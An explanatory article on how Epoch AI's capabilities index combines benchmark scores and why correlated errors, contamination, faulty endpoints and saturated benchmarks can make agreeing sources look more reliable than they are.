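Epoch's 13 tests include old and new versions of two FrontierMath sets, so only 11 are distinct. If a model has scores on both versions of a set, only its score on the new version counts.

Before combining the scores, Epoch adjusts them so that random guessing counts as zero. If it knows that a share of a benchmark's questions are faulty, it also rescales the scores so that the best achievable result counts as 100%. It then assumes, as Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains, that a model's expected score on a benchmark is

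σ(α(C − D))

Here σ is the same function as in CAISI's formula, but C is the model's capability, D is the difficulty of a whole benchmark instead of a single task, and α is the benchmark's slope, or how sharply it separates models. A model needs about 13 more index points to go from 20% to 80% on a benchmark with a slope of 0.21, and about 35 more on one with a slope of 0.08. Epoch estimates all the values together and fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

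If a model has several scores on a benchmark, from different providers or reasoning settings, Epoch keeps the highest. This discards most results that a faulty provider has lowered, but it also favours models with more attempts. If five providers serve equally good copies of a model and each score has a standard error of 3 points, the highest will be about 3.5 points too high on average.

Epoch AI's index formula gives each benchmark its own amount of random error but has no term for error that several benchmarks share. If contamination raised a model's scores on ten public benchmarks, its index score would rise, but the margin of error would not widen to account for the shared cause. Epoch warns that developers can optimise for certain benchmarks, and cites some evidence that developers of open-weight models do so more aggressively. A separate risk is that developers report only flattering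 scores, which Epoch reduces by adding its own results and those of independent leaderboards.

Google DeepMind funded the paper behind the index, and two of its researchers are co-authors. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, Epoch has full rights over the index itself. The results don't obviously favour Google. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI in math* put OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra first with 166, Anthropic's Fable 5.1 second with 164 and another OpenAI model third. This is weak evidence against bias, since an index that favoured Google could still have placed it behind the leaders while understating the gap.

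Other measures of progress overlap with the index, so their agreement with it is weaker evidence than it seems. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) found that its capability scores predicted METR's time horizons well, with an R² of 0.85 (1 would be a perfect fit). Epoch now includes those time horizons among the index's inputs, so repeating the comparison today would be partly circular.

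Anthropic tracks whether its own models are improving faster using a modified copy of Epoch's index, which adds hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks to Epoch's public data. In its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic estimated that its models had recently been improving between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on where it placed the change in trend. It named the choice of benchmarks as its greatest uncertainty. If both indexes show a jump, they corroborate each other only partly, because Anthropic's internal tests add some new evidence but the two indexes share a method and much of their data.

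### Why agreement can mislead

Suppose k sources estimate the same score, each with a standard error of s, and any two of their errors have a correlation of ρ. A correlation of 0 means that the errors are unrelated, and a correlation of 1 means that they are identical. The standard error of the average is

SE = s × √((1 + (k − 1)ρ) / k)

If five sources each have an error of 4 points and their errors are unrelated, their average has an error of 4 × √(1/5), or 1.8 points. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the average has an error of 4 × √(3/5), or 3.1 points, the same as averaging 5/3, or about 1.7, independent sources.

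We can treat each source's error as a part shared by all sources plus a part of its own. At a correlation of 0.5, each part has a typical size of 2.8 points. Averaging five sources reduces the separate parts to 1.3 points, but the shared part would stay at 2.8 even with a hundred sources.

Shared errors also make the sources agree more closely, which makes the average look more reliable than it is. A reader who doesn't know the correlation would normally judge the error from the spread of the five scores:

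| Correlation | Typical spread of the five scores | Error a reader would infer | Actual error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 0.5 | 2.8 | 1.3 | 3.1 |
| 0.9 | 1.3 | 0.6 | 3.8 |

Suppose a forecaster plans to raise an alarm if the average comes out 6 points above the expected level. Chance alone will cause a false alarm about once in 2,500 times if the errors are unrelated, and about once in 38 if their correlation is 0.5. Adding a sixth source with the same correlation reduces the error only from 3.10 to 3.06. Adding one whose errors are unrelated to the others' reduces it to 2.45 if the forecaster gives that source the right weight, 37.5%.

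The correlation of 0.5 is an illustration, and the true value will depend on the model and the benchmarks. Shared errors matter less when comparing two models, because an error that affects both equally cancels out. When Epoch AI corrected FrontierMath, it fixed 135 problems and removed 12, according to its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. Scores rose, but the ranking stayed similar. Trends are more vulnerable to shared errors, which can grow over time, for example as more of a benchmark's answers leak into training data.

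### Reading the scores as warning signs

Someone watching for a dangerous jump in ability should ask what could be wrong with all the sources at once. Some shared failures would cause a false alarm, while others would hide a real jump:

| Shared failure | Likely effect | Measurement that could expose it |
|---|---|---|
| The main API serves a faulty copy | Scores too low | For open weights, a run on the evaluator's own hardware |
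| Public questions are in the training data | Scores too high | A held-out test of similar difficulty |
| Answer keys or hidden tests are wrong | Scores usually too low | An expert review of the tasks that strong models fail |
| The harness mishandles some replies | Scores usually too low | A second harness with separate code |
| Token budgets are too small | Scores too low, especially on long tasks | The same tasks at several larger budgets |
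| The leading models are near the maximum score | Progress looks too slow | Harder tasks |
| The benchmarks leave out an ability | A jump goes unnoticed | A different type of task |

The last two failures already occur in some indices. Anthropic found that most of the benchmarks in its index were too easy to measure Mythos Preview precisely. Epoch's general index includes almost no hacking tests, so a model could become much better at attacking computers without its score changing much. Epoch therefore publishes a separate hacking index with 34 additional benchmarks, described in *Domain-specific ECI*. That index is more relevant for readers concerned about cyberattacks.

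A new measurement is most useful if it changes something the existing sources have in common. Running GPQA-Diamond on one's own hardware can reveal a faulty endpoint, but it won't reveal contamination, because the questions are the same. A held-out test sent through the usual API can reveal contamination but not a faulty endpoint. CAISI avoided both problems when it ran V4 Pro on PortBench.

Outside testers can't run closed models, which usually set the records, on their own hardware. The best substitute is to send a small set of unpublished tasks from an account the developer can't identify, and to run them at more than one token budget. If the jump in scores also appears on these tasks, contamination and special treatment become much less likely explanations. If it doesn't, the forecaster should check whether the new tasks are harder or of a different kind before dismissing the jump.
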